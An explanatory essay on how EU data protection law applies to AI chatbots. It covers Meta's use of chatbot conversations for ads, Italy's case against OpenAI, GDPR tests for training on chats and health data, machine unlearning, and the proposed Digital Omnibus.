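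Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) that consent works when people are asked to choose rarely, can easily picture the harm and have a reason to take the decision seriously. A patient's consent to surgery meets all three conditions. Meta's choice between paying and accepting tracking, shown to someone who opened Instagram to look at a friend's baby, may meet only the first.

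### Chats with Meta AI

On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would begin using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its services. More than a billion people a month were already using the chatbot. The change took effect on 16 December 2025 and covers both spoken and typed conversations. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

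Meta did not offer a way to opt out of having AI chats used for advertising. People can adjust which advertising topics they see, or they can stop talking to the chatbot, which is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta uses chats with the bot on WhatsApp this way only if the user has linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts. Messages between friends remain encrypted, but Meta receives the questions people send to Meta AI.

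Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. That protects the most obvious secrets, as long as Meta's software recognises them. If a woman asks for cheap meals without butter or red meat because of her cholesterol, but doesn't mention it, the software may classify her question as cooking. In the Flo case, Meta's terms also prohibited developers from sending health data, but Meta received it anyway.

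The change did not apply at launch in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. To introduce it in the EU, Meta would probably need the kind of consent it has been arguing over since 2023, because it would be combining chatbot data with data from its social networks. American users get the chatbot and the targeted ads together, with no consent screen and no option to pay to avoid the targeting.

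OpenAI's European terms for ChatGPT come closer to what the consumer groups want from Meta, because they let users refuse personalised ads without paying extra. But the campaigners' objection to Meta's less personalised ads applies more strongly to ChatGPT's generic ads, which depend on the current chat. A single chat about debt or a lump in the breast can reveal far more than an evening of looking at holiday photographs, and more than most people's entire Facebook history.

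## The Italian regulator's case against OpenAI

OpenAI trains on Europeans' chats without asking them first. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against the company. In March 2023 it stopped ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, and in December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

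### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software error let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have shown them the names, email addresses and last four card digits of some paying subscribers. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, 440 Italians were potentially affected.

The Garante opened an investigation after press reports of the error and soon found more serious problems. OpenAI had not properly explained that it trained on people's data and had no clear legal ground for doing so. It did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there.

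On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order. Among other things, OpenAI had to publish an explanation of its training, let people object to that training, correct or erase false information about them, and ask users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their chats. It could instead ask for consent or rely on legitimate interests. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, which did not require it to ask for consent, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again at the end of April.

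The change probably mattered most to people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that before the order, users could opt out of training but other people could not. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the company promised a new opt-out form for EU citizens. A woman whose old blog posts OpenAI had collected could now object, if she knew it had them.

### What the fine was for

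The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for three failures dating from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. OpenAI could not show that it had settled on a legal ground for training before the training began, since it first drafted its assessment in February 2023. Its privacy policy was only in English and referred to improving its services, which few readers would take to mean training a language model. OpenAI also had no age check. About 1.8 million Italians were using ChatGPT each month by March 2023, but the Garante thought the training could involve nearly everyone in Italy who had personal information online.

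Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for the way OpenAI ran a publicity campaign. The Garante had told OpenAI to inform the public through the main Italian media, on terms agreed beforehand. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers and gave an interview to *La Repubblica* without first agreeing the terms. The last €320,000 was for reporting the March error to the Irish regulator instead of the Garante. The total fine was about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and the legal maximum was 4 per cent.

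OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not foreseen ChatGPT's success. The Garante replied that the GDPR applies before a company starts using people's data, however popular the product becomes. This seems right. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify training on chats. It sent that question to Ireland's data protection regulator, along with its complaint about false information.

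### The Rome judgment

Under the European Union's "one-stop shop" system, a company that handles data across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish company four days after the March 2023 error. The Irish regulator formally recognised this company as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

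The Garante thought it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it passed only continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed. Judge Damiana Colla held that a case belongs to whichever authority is in charge when the final decision is made, which here was November 2024. Otherwise, she reasoned, an authority would have to establish what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it could decide the case. The court had already suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

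Colla annulled the decision on this point, so he did not consider OpenAI's other nine objections. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The Irish regulator does not appear to have ruled on the questions it received.

The one-stop shop saves companies from facing some thirty regulators over the same practice and spares the regulators duplicate work. But it also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an EU office. Companies without an EU office can't use the one-stop shop. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI*. Its failings included a delay in naming an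 EU representative, which the GDPR requires of companies with no base in the EU.

### Legitimate interests in three steps

The GDPR offers six legal grounds for using personal data: consent, a contract, a legal duty, protecting someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. Companies that rely on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test. At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board applied the test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted three days before the Garante announced its fine.

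The company must first have a genuine purpose that is lawful, clearly stated and not speculative. The Board gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users, so OpenAI should have little trouble meeting this requirement, provided it states its purpose more specifically than "improving our services".

The company must then need the data, and it fails this test if it could do the job about as well with less personal data, or none. OpenAI can argue that invented conversations don't show how real people misunderstand an answer. But Anthropic built a competing chatbot while it still trained mainly on chats whose users had opted in, which suggests a company can rely on chats from willing users. Anthropic evidently came to want more chats, though.

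Finally, the company must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Regulators look at how private the data is, what could happen to it and whether people would expect the use. The Board counts financial and location data as highly private, although neither is special category data. It warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users expect it. Companies can improve their position with safeguards that the law doesn't already require, such as replacing names with false ones or waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object.

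People have a right to object when a company relies on this ground. Normally a person must give reasons related to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. OpenAI's training switch is more generous because it lets users opt out without giving a reason. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but only people with an account can use the switch.

Under this test, training on a chat about pasta is probably lawful, but it is much harder to justify training on the bank statement of a woman with debts who wanted help with a budget and may never have opened the settings.

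### The extra rule for health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special category data, including health data, unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them, so a company needs an exception as well as a legal ground. For a chatbot, the most realistic exception is explicit consent. Other exceptions cover data that people have clearly made public themselves, and medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, a duty that chatbot companies do not have.

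The EU's highest court reads "health data" broadly. In the *Lindenapotheke* case, a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because he had not obtained customers' consent to use their health data. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that the customers' order details were health data because they allowed conclusions about someone's health. A customer might have been buying for someone else, but the court required only a certain probability that the medicines were for the customer.

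By that standard, someone who asks a chatbot which antihistamine won't make her drowsy has supplied health data, as did many of the people whose ChatGPT histories Zaman and Hoque studied. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the Court had also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers all of it. Read literally, these rulings make it unlawful to train on Europeans' unfiltered chats without explicit consent.

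OpenAI told the Garante that it separates chats from accounts, filters out identifiers, and has people check that sensitive requests stay out of the labelled training data. This could be a good answer if the filters work well, but no regulator seems to have published a test of them. The Board's opinion doesn't discuss Article 9 beyond a reminder that it applies.

### When a model contains personal data

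The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers would like to treat a finished model as anonymous because it consists of numbers rather than records. The Board rejected this as a general rule. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge each model separately.

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training material, and an insignificant risk of ordinary questions bringing such data out. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer must supply evidence, such as records of what it filtered out and the results of simulated attacks.

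Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in July 2024. It argued that language models store only statistical relations between fragments of words, so people have rights over a model's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. That position became harder to defend in November 2025, when a Munich court found in a copyright case that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics, because simple prompts produced them almost word for word.

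If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend on whether the model is anonymous and who uses it.

| Who uses the model | Personal data still in it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it | Yes | Regulators decide case by case, and the breach counts against the company if it relies on legitimate interests |
| Another company | Yes | It should have checked how the developer obtained the data, especially if a regulator or court had already found a breach |
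| Either | No | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the breach does not affect its use |

Regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the data. If partial deletion is impossible, they can order it to delete all the data or even the model, as long as this is proportionate. An order to delete a model with hundreds of millions of users would be hard to defend as proportionate, and by the time a case ends the company has usually replaced the model. The last row of the table also favors developers, because a company that trains a model unlawfully and then anonymizes it may pay a fine but can keep the product.

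### A son, his mother and a diagnosis

Suppose Jonas, who lives in Munich, pastes a hospital letter about his mother's Parkinson's disease into ChatGPT and asks what to expect. The letter includes her name and date of birth.

Jonas has not broken the GDPR, because it does not cover what people do for purely personal or family reasons. It would apply if he were her paid carer and asked as part of his job. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for what happens to the letter after he sends it.

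OpenAI relies on its contract with Jonas to answer his questions, but it has no contract with his mother, so it must rely on legitimate interests to process her data. Helping a worried son is a good purpose, and she might well approve. Article 9 is the main obstacle, because she has not given explicit consent and Jonas can't give it for her unless he has legal authority to act on her behalf. None of the other exceptions clearly fits. Read strictly, the law would stop a chatbot from answering a common kind of question.

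German judges have tried to avoid this kind of result. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It held that the ban on processing sensitive data covered facts about other people in those posts only once the person concerned asked for removal. The ruling was preliminary and concerned public posts, so it might not extend to a private hospital letter.

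| What the mother can demand | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| To be told that OpenAI has her data | A company need not do this if it would take disproportionate effort |
| A copy of the data | OpenAI would have to find her in her son's account, and his own privacy limits what it may show her |
| An end to training on it | OpenAI can refuse if it has compelling grounds |
| Deletion of the letter | Little, if the use was unlawful and she can identify the chat |
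| Deletion from a trained model | No reliable method |
| Compensation | She must prove damage |

She can complain to a German authority, which would pass the case to Ireland. Compensation is possible but likely to be small. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court ruled that losing control of one's data can itself count as damage, and suggested about €100 in a case about Facebook profiles. She would do best to ask Jonas to delete the chat, if he has told her about it.

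### Why a model can't simply forget her

Each training text slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and later texts change them again, so no single parameter contains the mother's diagnosis.

The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the letter, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. This works for smaller systems, but a language model gets much of its ability from training on all the data together.

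Developers can also train a model further to suppress certain information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated this way retained about 21 per cent of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored the models' parameters less precisely, a routine way of making models cheaper to run, the figure rose to about 83 per cent, which showed that much of the information had still been there.

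OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects false statements about people with further training where possible, and otherwise filters the output. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped when it was about to write certain names, including that of the American law professor Jonathan Turley, whom it had earlier falsely accused of sexual harassment. Such a filter is crude because it also affects everyone else with the same name, and the company has to keep the name to block it.

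The model itself probably poses little risk to the mother. Models memorise text mostly when it appears many times, as song lyrics do, and her letter would appear once. The copy in Jonas's chat history is a greater danger, and OpenAI can delete that. Erasure from models matters more to people whose names and misfortunes appear all over the web.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would state in the GDPR that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest. The balancing test would remain, and people would get an unconditional right to object. A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in training material despite a company's efforts to keep it out. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep it out of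 the model's output.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but their version would still make AI training easier, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In mid-November it was still a proposal, and the Council and the European Parliament must agree on a text before it becomes law.

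Supporters want simpler rules so that European companies can compete. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the promised saving as €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, including cookie banners, so it is little evidence of the value of the AI rules. The better argument for simpler rules is that they would give developers more certainty. Under the Board's opinion, almost everything depends on the individual case, so a small developer can't know in advance whether its training is lawful. A large company can afford to find out in court, as OpenAI did.

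The privacy organisation noyb calls the plan theft in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, and says the Council's version creates "massive loopholes for AI". Its founder, Max Schrems, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations to use". This overstates the change, since companies would still have to weigh people's interests and honour objections. But people can object only if they know who has their data, and Jonas's mother doesn't know who has hers.

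Other critics object to how the Commission prepared the package. According to Turki's report on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, it did not carry out a full impact assessment first, and a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Robin Berjon, a technology strategist, argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that a few provisions would simplify the law but more would work against the Commission's own aims. He thinks businesses invest where the rules are dependable. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by contrast, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv accuses the Council of retreating from simplification.

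For chatbots, much would depend on the exception for leftover sensitive data, which seems designed for a medical detail that slips into a huge collection of web pages. Because people often discuss health in chats, a company would find it harder to claim that such data was there by accident.

### Health and finance features in Europe

OpenAI doesn't offer connected medical records or bank accounts in the European Union, and it doesn't appear to have publicly explained why. Part of the reason may be practical, since b.well's network links American providers.

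The law is probably also part of the reason, because Article 9 makes it hard to train on conversations about medical records by default. EU payments law requires companies that read bank accounts at a customer's request to register with a financial regulator and get the customer's explicit consent.

Europeans can still upload the same documents by hand, and the ordinary training setting then applies to the conversation.
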